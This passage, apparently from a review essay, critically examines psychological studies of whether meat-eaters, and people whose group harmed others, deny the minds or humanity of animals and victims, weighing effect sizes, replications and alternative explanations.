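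This fits a shared assumption that humans rank above animals, which vegetarians may have absorbed too. Leach and colleagues suggest that it is a remnant of a long history in which people took animals to be mindless, but their evidence for this account is also incomplete. If a belief in human superiority drives the bias, people who hold that belief more strongly should show more bias. But in the first group of meat-eaters, those who scored high on *speciesism*, the view that species membership by itself decides how much a being matters morally, did not update more unevenly than those who scored low (β = −0.05, interval −0.13 to 0.02). People who favoured social hierarchy did not update more unevenly either.

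The assumption might be so widespread that a questionnaire does not detect the relevant differences. It might also have a motive of its own, since people prefer to see humans as distinct from other animals, and vegetarians have as much to gain from that distinction as butchers do. Or people may simply have learned to be cautious about animal minds, perhaps from teachers who warned them against treating pets as little people. In that case no present wish is involved, though an earlier generation's interest in using animals may have helped make the caution customary. The updating task cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers did not vary what anyone stood to gain.

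The study also provides little evidence about suffering. Only two of the sixteen capacities were simple emotions, and most of the rest, such as planning, tool use and spatial reasoning, concern agency more than experience. Participants whose belief in pigs' minds increased more did not go on to express more moral concern for pigs.

### Remembering selectively

Memory tests give researchers another way to measure error without settling what animals are like, because they can check participants' answers against the text they read. *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, by Leach, Sutton and colleagues, reports nine experiments that used this method with 3,162 people. In the first six, participants read a mock scientific article about an animal. Eight statements suggested that it had a mind, for example that it could fish food out of narrow holes with a stick. Eight suggested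 that it did not, for example that it could not recognise itself in a mirror. A few minutes later, participants took a surprise memory test.

Meat-eaters who had read about dogs recalled more of the evidence for a mind than against it, while those who had read about pigs recalled both equally. The same gap appeared between pigs in a sanctuary and pigs bound for slaughter, and between invented animals that people kept as pets and invented animals that they hunted. Across these experiments, meat-eaters recalled 15 per cent more evidence for minds than against them when the animal was a companion, while the difference for food animals was 2 per cent. Vegetarians and vegans recalled 19 per cent more evidence for minds than against them, whether the animal was a dog or a pig.

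Diet and the use of the animal both affect memory, as the theory of motivated denial predicts, though they did not do so with updating. But measured against the text, meat-eaters remembered food animals accurately, while their memory of pets and vegetarians' memory of all the animals were biased. One experiment included wild animals as a neutral case. Meat-eaters' memory favoured the minds of pets over those of wild animals by 0.35 standard deviations. The difference between wild and hunted animals was smaller (0.24) and just missed statistical significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that affection for an animal leads people to remember it as having more of a mind than that wanting to eat it leads them to remember it as having less.

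A larger experiment, with 1,000 meat-eaters, tested when the bias enters. Half learned whether the invented animal was a pet or food before they read the article, and half learned it afterwards. The timing made no difference, so the bias cannot come from careless or hostile reading. Other tests showed that people were readier to say they had seen statements about pets' minds, but had not stored those statements more accurately. Leach and colleagues take this as a sign of motive, because wishes usually affect what people report more than what they have stored. But sensible guessing could produce the same pattern, since someone who can't quite remember an article about a pet will fill the gaps with what she knows of pets.

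The researchers retested some participants after a week. By then, meat-eaters' recall had shifted towards evidence against minds, whatever the animal. Vegetarians' and vegans' recall had not shifted, although they too had become less ready to say that they had seen evidence for a mind.

These shifts matter if what people remember affects what they believe, and the last three experiments suggest that it does. Participants read the sixteen statements one at a time and were told to remember or forget each. One group was told to remember six of the eight statements supporting the view that animals have minds and two of the eight against it, and the other group was told the reverse. The group told to remember more evidence for minds later rated the animals' minds higher, by about half a standard deviation. But the two groups were equally concerned about harming or eating the animals.

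### Avoiding the information

People who avoid evidence about animal minds do not have to explain it away or forget it. *Unpalatable truths* (Leach, Piazza and colleagues, 2022) found that people more strongly attached to meat were less interested in reading articles about intelligent pigs. They were no less interested in articles about intelligent dogs or unintelligent pigs, so they were not simply bored by animals or by science.

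The researchers then asked 707 meat-eaters to give their impressions of a website, which was either a scientific article or an online butcher's shop. Pop-up windows gave information about either food animals, such as a pig's ability to plan, or companion animals. The more attached people were to meat, the faster they closed the windows about food animals (β = −0.17), but attachment to meat made no difference for the windows about dogs, cats and horses. Each window also had a link to further information, but only 42 people clicked on any, too few to show a pattern.

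The effects are small, and the studies do not establish cause and effect, because someone who has never cared about pigs will probably both eat more pork and read less about pigs. The avoidance was also far from complete, since participants generally found articles about intelligent animals more interesting than those about unintelligent ones.

Surveys suggest that many people also prefer not to know how farmers treat animals. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, questioned 1,000 people in Oklahoma. Depending on the wording, between 24 and 44 per cent said they did not want to know how farmers raise pigs. When the researchers then let people choose between a picture of typical housing for pregnant sows and a blank page, about a third chose the blank page, even when they would have to look at it for twenty seconds. Bell and colleagues also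 report a Dutch study by Onwezen and van der Weele (2016), in which about 27 per cent of consumers admitted to ignoring information about meat production, although they were concerned about human responsibility.

The reasons people gave for not wanting to know are less damning than the behaviour. Large majorities said they trusted farmers or had more important things to think about, and only about a third said they feared feeling guilty. Bell and colleagues also asked people who did want to know why others might not, and most named guilt. People often describe others' motives more frankly than their own, so the true share who fear guilt is probably between a third and two thirds. Sunstein (2025), in *Deliberate Ignorance and Animal Welfare*, adds that people may avoid the facts because they expect that learning them would mean having to change their behaviour.

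Someone may choose the blank page because she suspects that sows feel a great deal. This avoidance then protects her from guilt without any mind denial.

### Keeping the animal out of mind

Many meat-eaters don't think about animals when they eat. Psychologists call this mental separation of meat from animal *dissociation*. In a 2016 experiment by Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle, people who saw a picture of a roast pig without its head associated the meat with the animal less than people who saw the pig with its head on. They also felt less empathy and disgust, and were more willing to eat the meat.

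Buttlar, Hahn and Chambon (2025), in *A Matter of Preparation*, separated two ways of preparing meat that hide the animal, chopping and cooking. They analysed the reactions of 1,189 American meat-eaters to a picture of one meat dish, which was raw or cooked, and either a recognisable cut or chopped up. Chopping and cooking each reduced the compassion that people reported, but only cooking made them want to eat the dish more. The evidence that dissociation produced these effects is indirect, because they did not measure it or ask for whom people felt compassion. People who reported more compassion tended to want the dish more, and some may have been thinking of family dinners rather than the animal.

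*Dissociating meat from its animal origins* (2020), a review of 21 publications, concluded that all of them supported a central role for dissociation in eating meat. None seems to have measured what people ate.

Meat-eaters can dissociate meat from animals by habit or by effort, and the two relate differently to mind denial. Benningstad, Rothgerber and Kunst (2024), in *Development of the Passive and Active Meat-Animal Dissociation Scale (MADS)*, measured both. The passive items include "Animals rarely come to mind when I eat meat", and the active items describe making a big effort not to think of animals. Among 300 American meat-eaters, scores on the two were unrelated.

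Passive dissociators attributed somewhat less experience and agency to animals (correlations of −0.18 and −0.19) and had less empathy. People who actively pushed the animal out of mind had more empathy, and they attributed more agency to animals (0.21) and about as much experience as others did. They seem to make the effort because they take the animal's mind seriously. If they could persuade themselves that a pig feels nothing, they would not need to keep it out of their thoughts. Rothgerber found in 2013 that people who dissociated more actively ate less meat, which suggests that their unease also has some effect on their diet.

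### Granting the mind and ignoring its moral weight

People can also believe that an animal has a mind and carry on eating it. Leach, Piazza and colleagues summarise experiments by Piazza and Loughnan (2016) in which participants considered an animal either as intelligent and inquisitive or as lacking these traits. Some considered an animal they ate, such as the pig, and others considered one eaten only in other cultures, such as the tapir, a pig-like mammal. Participants attributed more mind to both kinds of animal when they considered them intelligent. This also affected how acceptable they thought it was to farm and eat the unfamiliar animal, but not pigs.

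Participants gave weight to a tapir's intelligence but not to a pig's, which suggests bias. Disregarding the pig's intelligence could be defended on the principle that only an animal's capacity to suffer affects whether we may kill it, but that principle would apply to tapirs too. The inconsistency is between groups of people, however, since each participant judged only one animal.

Self-interest is one explanation for the difference. Another is that people have had many years to form a view on eating pigs but may never have thought about tapirs, and new information changes settled opinions less than new ones. Testing an animal that participants know well but do not eat, such as the horse in Britain, would help to separate these explanations. If the horse's intelligence affected their judgement as the tapir's did, familiarity could not explain why the pig's intelligence made no difference.

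Piazza and Loughnan's participants did not deny that pigs are clever, and the other studies also found that beliefs about minds can change without changing moral judgements. In the memory experiments, participants who had to remember the evidence for pigs' minds thought more highly of those minds but were no more troubled about eating pigs. A survey of beliefs about pigs' minds alone would show no bias in these people, even if their appetite for pork had shaped their moral judgement.

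## Experiments on animals eaten as food

In the updating studies, researchers varied the evidence about an animal's mind but not people's appetite for the animal. Other psychologists gave everyone much the same facts about cows or sheep, then fed some participants beef, reminded them of the abattoir or set a plate of roast lamb in front of them. If those participants then rate the animal's mind lower than the others do, differences in information are unlikely to be the reason.

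### Dried beef and a tree kangaroo

*The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), which gave the meat paradox its name, reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants ate dried beef or dried nuts, then answered questions about animals in general and a cow in particular. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave the cow a lower moral status.

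Eating beef affected beliefs about the cow's mind only indirectly. It changed participants' answers on another measure, and people who gave those answers also tended to attribute fewer mental states to the cow. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference between beef eaters and nut eaters in the mental states they attributed. The result also doesn't quite fit the theory. If people deny that the cow can suffer in order to care less about it, eating beef should have most clearly affected their beliefs about its suffering, but it most clearly affected how much they cared.

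Eating beef also makes people think of cows as food, which might change their view of cows even if they had nothing to feel guilty about. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) tried to isolate the effect of this thought in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*. They recruited 80 Americans through a website for small paid jobs and had them read about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, a country none of them had visited. One group read only that the animal was common and bred fast. Another read that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. A third read that local people collect and cook the kangaroos that storms have killed. A fourth read that local people hunt and cook the animal.

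Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much the kangaroo would suffer if someone harmed it. Those who had read about cooking gave lower ratings than those who had read the plain description. Death in a storm made no difference, and neither did whether the animal was hunted or collected. Reading about cooking had no significant direct effect on how much moral treatment people thought the kangaroo deserved (β = −0.19, p = 0.097). It affected those judgments only through the ratings of suffering, the reverse of the pattern in the beef experiment. With about twenty people in each group, the estimates of the effects and of the differences between them are imprecise.

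Bratanova and colleagues asked about a kangaroo, a distant animal, so that participants would have no behaviour of their own to excuse. They argue that the word "food" is enough to cause mind denial, because it draws attention to taste and tenderness and away from whether the animal can suffer. When participants completed open sentences about the kangaroo, those who had read about cooking mentioned food-related features 1.65 times on average, compared with 0.03 for the others. If this account is right, people sometimes deny the minds of food animals without any wish to do so.

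The design doesn't remove motive completely, since a cooked kangaroo may remind American participants of the meat they eat themselves. Bratanova and colleagues think that categorising an animal as food and wanting to avoid guilt usually operate together. They point out that thinking of an animal as food should make people neglect everything irrelevant to eating, including the colour of its fur, whereas a wish to avoid guilt should mainly affect beliefs about the capacities that cause guilt, such as the capacity to feel pain.

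### Cows in a paddock and lamb on a plate

The main evidence for motivated denial about food animals comes from three studies of students at a large Australian university, reported in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012). In the first, a survey, 71 first-year psychology students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities, five from the experience dimension and five from agency. The scale ran from 1 (definitely does not possess) to 7 (definitely does possess). The students also said whether they would eat each animal, how bad they would feel about eating it and how wrong it would be.

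After leaving out eight vegetarians, the researchers averaged the answers for each animal. The more mind the students attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (r = −0.42), the worse they expected to feel about eating it (r = 0.77) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (r = 0.80). Selection could explain this pattern as well as denial could, because people may prefer to eat animals they already think have simple minds.

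In the next study, 66 meat-eating students each saw a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field and read that the animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass with its companions. They rated it on fifteen capacities, including pain, joy, planning, seeing and hearing. After five minutes on an unrelated task, they saw the other species, also in a field, and read that it would go to an abattoir, where people would kill and butcher it for supermarkets. The average rating was 4.30 for the animal bound for pasture and 4.08 for the animal bound for slaughter.

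Reading about slaughter reminds people of the meat they have eaten without changing what they stand to gain. The last study came closer to changing that gain. Bastian and colleagues told 128 students that the research was about consumer behaviour and, as a supposedly separate pilot study, had them rate a cow or a sheep that lived on a farm. Twenty minutes later, the students saw a list of foods, some of them meat, and learned that they would have to eat whatever they were given. Anyone unwilling could spend the same time crossing out the letter *e* in a text. Eight people refused to eat meat, which left 120.

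The remaining students then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat on the table. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards and half an apple. When the experimenter left to fetch plates and cutlery, the students rated the animal they had not rated before.

Participants waiting for an apple rated the second animal almost the same as the first (4.38 against 4.40). Those waiting for beef or lamb rated it lower (4.03 against 4.31). Both groups had thought about the origins of meat, so the prospect of eating it is the obvious explanation for the difference (p = 0.009). Of the three studies, this one comes closest to randomly assigning people a reason to think less of an animal.

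If the theory is right, denying the animal's mind should also make people feel better. The students waiting for meat were in a slightly worse mood than those waiting for an apple, but not significantly so. Across both groups, students whose ratings had fallen more reported somewhat less negative feeling (r = −0.19). Bastian and colleagues take this to mean that denial eased the discomfort. But the students who were not troubled by eating lamb may also have been those who thought sheep had little mental life.

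### The registered replication

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey and the pasture experiment in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, at a time when no one had published a direct replication of these studies. Their study was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, so the analysis couldn't be adjusted to suit the results. They recruited 1,000 Americans online and analysed the answers of 959 meat-eaters. The average age was 40, compared with 19 in the Australian samples.

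The survey gave nearly the same results as before. Each participant rated eight of the 32 animals, chosen at random. Across the animals, ratings of mind correlated negatively with willingness to eat the animal (−0.45, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.69 to −0.12) and positively with feeling bad about eating it (0.80) and thinking it wrong to eat it (0.83).

These correlations compare animals, not people. If motive shapes these beliefs, people who are more willing to eat animals should attribute less mind to them. When Jacobs and colleagues compared participants' average ratings, mind and willingness to eat were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.06). This comparison may understate the link, because some people give high ratings on every question and each person rated a different set of animals. But the correlation of −0.45 reflects what most meat-eaters agree on about which animals have simple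 minds and which ones people eat. It is little evidence that any of them denies animals minds in order to keep eating them.

The figure also depends on which animals the researchers choose. Jacobs and colleagues report that Possidónio and colleagues (2019) found no link between edibility and the capacity to think or feel in a set dominated by mammals and birds. Ruby and Heine (2012) found that people felt more disgust at eating animals they thought intelligent.

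The pasture experiment also replicated. On average, participants rated the animal bound for pasture 4.81 and the one bound for slaughter 4.66. The sample was large enough that chance is an implausible explanation for this difference. The effect size was *d* = 0.30 (interval 0.24 to 0.37), compared with 0.40 in the original.

This is a difference of 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, as if the average participant had lowered two of the fifteen capacity ratings by one point each. The *d* looks larger because it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of that change across participants, which was about half a point. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, about one point, gives roughly 0.15. The average is no evidence that anyone went from thinking that cows have minds to thinking that they have none.

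Jacobs and colleagues conclude that their findings support motivated denial. Their experiments show that reading about slaughter reliably lowers ratings of animals' minds a little, but because they closely repeat earlier experiments, they share the same ambiguities. They did not repeat the tasting experiment, which comes closest to varying personal interest, though they recommend doing so. For now, the claim that expecting to eat an animal lowers people's view of its mind depends mainly on data from 120 Australian students.

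### Later tests, and who denies more

*Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reproduced some of the tasting experiment's commitment in an online study. American meat-eaters chose a meat dish to cook in the following week, and the researchers promised to pay two of them, chosen at random, for the ingredients and their time. Participants then rated a cow or a pig twice, once with a picture of it in a field and once with a picture of its slaughter. Every participant chose a dish, so the study could not compare people who were about to eat meat with people who were not.

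In the first of two samples, ratings were 0.20 of a point lower with the slaughter picture. In the second, Tan and colleagues added a milder version, in which participants saw the animal in a field and only read that it was about to die for meat. This version was closer to the original pasture experiment, but it lowered ratings by only 0.04, which was not significant. With that many participants, there was about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as strong as the one in the registered replication. However, Tan and colleagues had changed the question to ask about "cows" or "pigs" in general instead of the animal in the picture, and the difference between the milder and stronger versions was also not significant. They also mention an experiment by Kunst and Hohle (2016) that found no effect of such reminders on mind ratings.

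| Study | Meat-eaters | What changed | Ratings (1 to 7) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | Pasture, then slaughter (text) | 4.30, 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues | 120 in both groups | Before and while expecting beef or lamb | 4.31, 4.03 | 0.28 |
| | | Before and while expecting an apple | 4.40, 4.38 | 0.02 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | Pasture, then slaughter (text) | 4.81, 4.66 | 0.15 |
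| Tan and colleagues | 311 | Field or slaughter (picture) | 4.84, 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues | 117 | Field, then slaughter (picture) | 4.94, 4.76 | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues | 115 | Field, then slaughter (text) | 5.01, 4.97 | 0.04 |

Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to know which people deny animals' minds more. If denial relieves a conflict between liking meat and caring about animals, it should be stronger in people who feel either side of the conflict more, and in people who cope badly with conflict in general. They measured personality, empathy, political attitudes and commitment to meat, and tested whether each predicted how far a person's ratings of animals' minds fell.

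In the first sample, seven of 34 such tests were significant. People who scored low on openness and intellect, or whose emotions were more volatile, denied more, as the theory would suggest. Tan and colleagues measured six of the seven traits again in the second sample, and none predicted denial. Three other traits did, out of 32 tested. People denied more if they were less open to experience, less able to regulate their emotions, or more committed to eating meat. Since one or two tests in 32 would be significant by chance, the safest conclusion is that nobody yet knows which personalities deny most.

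The results for commitment to meat and concern for animals matter more to the theory. Commitment to meat predicted denial in the second sample but not in the first. Compassion predicted it in neither sample, and empathy and solidarity with animals did not predict it in the first. The results for concern are awkward for an account in which caring about animals creates the pressure to deny their minds. The economic model of the meat paradox offers a partial defence. In that model, denial rises with concern up to a point and then falls, and a test for a steady trend could miss this pattern.

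A 2026 experiment suggests that seeing slaughter can also make people more aware of harm. For *The suppression of moral engagement in consumer responses to animal slaughter*, Fonseca, De Groeve and colleagues randomly assigned 392 British meat-eaters to see a picture of a chicken or pig bleeding at slaughter, or of a drumstick or pork chop. Those who saw the slaughter thought that eating meat did more harm to animals. The slaughter pictures did not directly make people more willing to replace meat, but they had an indirect effect through perceived harm and the belief that eating less meat would prevent it. This process was weaker in people more attached to meat.

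Fonseca and colleagues measured perceived harm, not perceived mind, so their results do not contradict the pasture experiment. After seeing a picture of a bleeding pig, a person can think eating pork does more harm than she had supposed and still rate the pig's capacity for joy slightly lower. But if the picture leads the average viewer to perceive more harm, any denial of mind it provokes is too weak to cancel that effect.

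Cultural comparisons should be informative, because the same species is eaten in one country and kept as a pet or protected in another. Bastian and colleagues noted that people seem to give whales and dogs more moral worth where they do not eat them. This observation concerns moral status and does not show whether the eaters also think that whales feel less. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that the Australian students had seemed more willing than their American participants to eat kangaroo, but they said that data from other cultures were lacking. Most of these experiments tested Australians or Americans. Even a clear difference between countries would be hard to interpret, since children learn what animals are like and which ones to eat from the same adults.

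### Could the ratings fall without a wish?

Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Bastian and colleagues questioned the students after the tasting experiment, and none had worked out its purpose. The purpose of the pasture experiment is easier to guess, because each participant answers the same questions about two farm animals, only one of which is going to die. In the peer reviews of the replication plan, published in *Does denial of animal minds explain the "meat paradox"?* (Chambers, 2022), Ben De Groeve warned that asking participants what had happened to the first animal, as an attention check, might help them guess the hypothesis. Jacobs and colleagues kept the question. It isn't obvious how guessing the hypothesis would affect the ratings, since a participant who thinks the researchers want to expose meat-eaters as hypocrites has a reason to keep her two ratings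 equal.

Asking the same person about both animals may also lead them to contrast the two. Jacobs and colleagues left out the five-minute task that had separated the ratings in Australia. They argued that this made inconsistent answers more noticeable to participants, so finding the effect anyway was stronger evidence for it. Florian Lange, another reviewer, had noted that the change could either encourage consistency or exaggerate the contrast. Contrast between adjacent questions is probably not the main cause, since the original experiment included the task and produced a slightly larger drop.

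Bastian reviewed the plan and worried that combining the survey and the experiment would make participants think about eating animals before they read about the paddock. Jacobs and colleagues varied the order of the two parts and found that the order made no difference.

A second rating might also fall because people are tired or bored, and in both versions of the pasture experiment the animal bound for slaughter always came second. Two findings make this explanation less likely. The students waiting for an apple also rated an animal twice, and their ratings barely changed. Tan and colleagues varied which picture came first in their first sample and found no effect of order.

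A harder problem is that the pasture experiment has no comparison cow whose future is left unstated. The pasture sentence mentions other cows and a life spent grazing, which may well suggest company and contentment. If readers rated that cow higher for joy and desires, the gap would look the same as if they had marked down the cow bound for the abattoir, but only marking down would be denial. The tasting experiment avoids this problem because the students expecting meat and those expecting an apple rated the same animals. Tan and colleagues used a plainer comparison, an animal standing in a field with other farm animals, and found a drop with the slaughter picture but almost none with the slaughter sentence. That is what we would expect if the pasture sentence had produced part of the original gap, though they had also changed the question. Some people may also answer a slightly different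 question from the one asked. An animal that will die tomorrow has little use for plans or goals, so a participant might mark it down on those without thinking it less able to feel pain. The published averages combine planning and goals with pain and fear, so they don't show which ratings differed.

The word "slaughter" may also change how people picture the animal. Bastian and colleagues considered whether a reminder of meat makes people see the animal as a body to be used, and whether people attribute less mind to anything they see suffer harm. They rejected both explanations because the students waiting for an apple had written an essay on meat production without lowering their ratings. But reading about slaughter had lowered ratings in the pasture experiment, and one reason the researchers gave for the difference was that the essay writers could avoid words such as "butchered" and "killed".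 If so, the essays don't show what those words do, and the argument against the two explanations holds only for the tasting experiment.

Vegetarians provide a better check because they read the same words but have no meat-eating to defend. Bastian and colleagues gave the pasture experiment to 57 vegetarian students, recruited around a vegetarian restaurant on campus, who rated the two animals almost identically (5.06 for pasture and 5.07 for slaughter). This is the strongest evidence that the drop depends on eating meat. However, the vegetarians were older than the meat-eaters and may already have had slaughter in mind whenever they thought about farm animals, so the sentence may have changed nothing for them. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment and test whether the effect is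 stronger in people who eat meat. This would be more informative than another replication with meat-eaters alone.

Even when the animal was bound for pasture, vegetarians rated its mind about three quarters of a point higher than meat-eaters did. That gap is more than three times the drop that the reminder of slaughter produced. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated discomfort over a lifetime may gradually change how people see the animals they eat, until they no longer feel any conflict. If so, a short experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder after years of denial, and most of the difference between vegetarians and meat-eaters comes from long-standing denial that occurs without a reminder.

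Selection, in which people's views of animals influence their diet, explains the same difference more simply. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found that vegetarians and vegans attribute more mind than meat-eaters do to most categories of animal, not only those that people eat. If meat-eaters lowered their estimates only to excuse eating meat, we would expect the difference to be limited to those animals. Denial might spread from cows to animals that nobody eats, but it seems at least as likely that people regarded animals in general differently before they chose their diets.

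## Groups harmed by one's own group

A meat-eater who lowers her opinion of a cow's mind is protecting a habit she means to keep. People may also want to think less of a victim when the harm is long over. Someone who learns that her country once massacred its neighbours took no part in the killing, but the news threatens her view of her own group. Believing that the victims were slightly less human than her own people would help her keep a clear conscience. Psychologists have looked for this kind of denial by telling people what their group did and then asking them what the victims feel.

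### Massacres and uniquely human emotions

Much of this research follows three experiments reported in *Not quite human* (Castano and Giner-Sorolla, 2006). In one, participants read about the deaths of many aliens, for which humans either were or were not responsible. In the others, British participants read about Aboriginal Australians, and white Americans read about Native Americans.

The measure was infrahumanisation, which concerns the emotions that people think only humans feel. In the alien experiment, participants rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. The researchers compared these ratings with other people's earlier judgements of how unique to humans each emotion is. Participants who credit the aliens with plenty of fear and anger but little hope or shame give lower ratings to the more uniquely human emotions. The more steeply their ratings fall, the more they infrahumanise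 the aliens.

Castano and Giner-Sorolla found that participants infrahumanised the victims more when their own group had done the killing. Learning only that the victims had died in great numbers did not have this effect. This comparison was needed because reading about violence might change how people picture a group even if they feel no guilt. Vaes and colleagues describe experiments by Delgado and colleagues (2009) in which pictures of human violence led participants to infrahumanise an out-group unconnected to it. Giner-Sorolla, Leidner and Castano (2011), in *Dehumanization, demonization, and morality shifting*, take the difference between the two conditions as evidence that people place the victims outside the range of beings who deserve moral concern in order to make their own group's responsibility count for less.

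If people have such a motive, their guilt should be related to how far they infrahumanise the victims. Participants who learned of their group's killings felt more *collective guilt*, which is guilt about what one's group has done, but this guilt was unrelated to how far they infrahumanised the victims. Two opposite effects could have cancelled out, with guilt leading people to infrahumanise more and infrahumanising then reducing their guilt. *On the perils of glorifying the in-group* (Castano, 2008) discusses whether people use such strategies to prevent guilt and shame or to reduce them afterwards, but a correlation of roughly zero doesn't favour either answer.

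Čehajić, Brown and González (2009), in *What do I Care?*, tested how reminders of a group's wrongdoing affect its members' empathy for the victims. In one experiment, they reminded 124 non-indigenous people in Chile of wrongs done to indigenous Chileans, and blamed those wrongs on either the participants' group or individuals. In the other, 158 Serbs judged Bosnian Muslims, some after being reminded of Serbian responsibility for the genocide of the early 1990s. Participants who had read that their group was responsible attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims, and those who attributed fewer felt less empathy.

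However, the reminders also led people to see their group as more responsible, and people who saw it as more responsible felt more empathy. The same text could therefore make a reader both slightly more dismissive of the victims and slightly more sorry for them. The researchers assigned only the reminders at random, so they inferred both routes from correlations. People who already cared little about Bosnian Muslims might credit them with less remorse or tenderness for that reason.

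In their 2012 review, Vaes and colleagues treated the 2006 experiments as a clear demonstration that people deny victims' humanity to escape self-reproach. They also cite Zebel and colleagues (2008), who reminded Dutch participants that Dutch UN soldiers had failed to prevent the massacre of more than 7,000 Muslims at Srebrenica. The more participants dehumanised Bosnian Muslims, the less willing they were to support reparations, but ordinary prejudice would produce the same pattern even if participants felt no guilt.

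### Lagos and the garment industry

Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, tested the idea on harm that people in Britain are helping to cause now. They ran three preregistered studies, each with 252 British adults recruited online and divided equally among three conditions.

In the first study, one group read about how climate change harms people in Lagos, Nigeria, and then about how much British residents contribute to it. A second group read the same account of the harm and then read that multinational oil companies were to blame. A third group read about life in Lagos with no mention of climate change. The second study had the same design but was about harm to garment workers who make cheap fashion. One group read that British shoppers were to blame, another read that company bosses were, and a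 third read only about the industry's history.

If guilt causes denial, readers who learned that Britons were responsible should attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims than readers who learned that companies were responsible for the same harm. The texts did change people's ratings of harm and responsibility. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers of the two accounts of harm in Lagos rated the harm at 89 and 86, while those who had read only about life in the city rated it at 71. Readers who learned of Britain's contribution rated British responsibility at 63, and those who read about the oil companies rated it at 44. In the garment study, these ratings were 69 and 56.

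Participants then rated how much the people they had read about typically felt each of sixteen emotions, the same sixteen Čehajić and colleagues used. The table gives the average ratings. The Bayes factor compares the two groups that read about harm. A value of 3 means the data are three times as probable if blame makes no difference as if it makes one. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no difference, and a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

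| Emotions | Britons blamed | Companies blamed | No harm mentioned | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lagos** | | | | |
| Uniquely human, positive (hope, love) | 53.9 | 50.7 | 64.8 | 2.53 |
| Uniquely human, negative (shame, remorse) | 43.6 | 44.8 | 34.1 | 5.10 |
| Shared with animals, positive (joy, pleasure) | 52.4 | 48.9 | 64.3 | 2.96 |
| Shared with animals, negative (fear, sadness) | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.1 | 6.00 |
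| **Garment workers** | | | | |
| Uniquely human, positive | 32.6 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 2.67 |
| Uniquely human, negative | 50.2 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 5.74 |
| Shared with animals, positive | 22.9 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 2.50 |
| Shared with animals, negative | 73.2 | 74.5 | 57.4 | 5.17 |

Ratings did not differ significantly between blaming Britons and blaming companies. The evidence for no difference is moderate for emotions such as shame and weak for emotions such as hope. Participants gave slightly higher ratings for hope and love when Britons were to blame, whereas denial would lower them. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are consistent with a drop of at most seven points in the rating of any uniquely human emotion.

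Reading about the harm had a large effect, whoever had caused it. These participants attributed more negative and less positive emotion to the victims, both for emotions that people think animals share and for those they reserve for humans. They seem to have assumed, reasonably, that people in trouble are more frightened and ashamed and less hopeful than others.

In a less careful experiment, a researcher could easily mistake that assumption for denial. When the text about Lagos mentioned no harm, participants rated the shared emotions about 4 points higher on average than the uniquely human ones. When it described harm, the gap was about 11 points in both groups, mainly because ratings of fear, sadness and anger had risen so much. A researcher who compared only the readers who blamed Britain with those who read about no harm would conclude that responsibility had widened the gap, and might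 call this infrahumanisation. The Bosnian experiment is open to a similar doubt because it compared a reminder of genocide with no reminder. The Serbs who were reminded may have credited Bosnian Muslims with less hope and love because they pictured them in mourning.

The last of the three studies returned to Lagos with a method closer to that of Castano and Giner-Sorolla. Participants first rated 64 emotions on how uniquely human and how pleasant each one is. After a minute of thinking of uses for a brick, to take their minds off the ratings, they read one of the three texts and rated how typical each emotion was of people in Lagos. An emotion rated 50 points more uniquely human was rated less typical, by about 6 points among readers who learned of British responsibility, 10 points among those who read that oil companies were responsible, and 7 or 8 points among those whose text mentioned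 no harm. These differences between the groups were not significant. Pleasantness mattered more. An emotion rated 50 points more pleasant scored about 16 points higher on typicality when the text mentioned no harm, but 10 to 16 points lower when it described harm.

This study is less sensitive than one might expect from its long list of emotions, because the analysis counted each emotion, not each participant, as one observation. Among readers who blamed oil companies, the correlation between how human an emotion was and how typical it seemed was about −0.35. Among those who learned that the British were responsible, it would have had to reach about −0.62 for the difference to be significant. The study therefore rules out only a large effect, though the small difference it found went against the prediction.

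### The statistics behind the earlier findings

Brennan and colleagues also re-examined the results they had failed to reproduce. To show that guilt causes infrahumanisation, a researcher has to find a statistical *interaction*, in which responsibility lowers ratings of uniquely human emotions more than ratings of shared ones. Otherwise participants may be attributing less emotion of every kind.

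In the 2006 paper, the interaction was significant in the second experiment but narrowly missed significance in the first (p < 0.06). In the 2009 paper, it was not significant in Chile (p = 0.08) or Bosnia (p = 0.83). In each case the researchers then compared the conditions for particular kinds of emotion and reported the pattern they had predicted. When an interaction is not significant, such comparisons cannot show that responsibility affected uniquely human emotions in particular. Perhaps for this reason, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues cited only the Chilean experiment when they listed similar findings in 2011.

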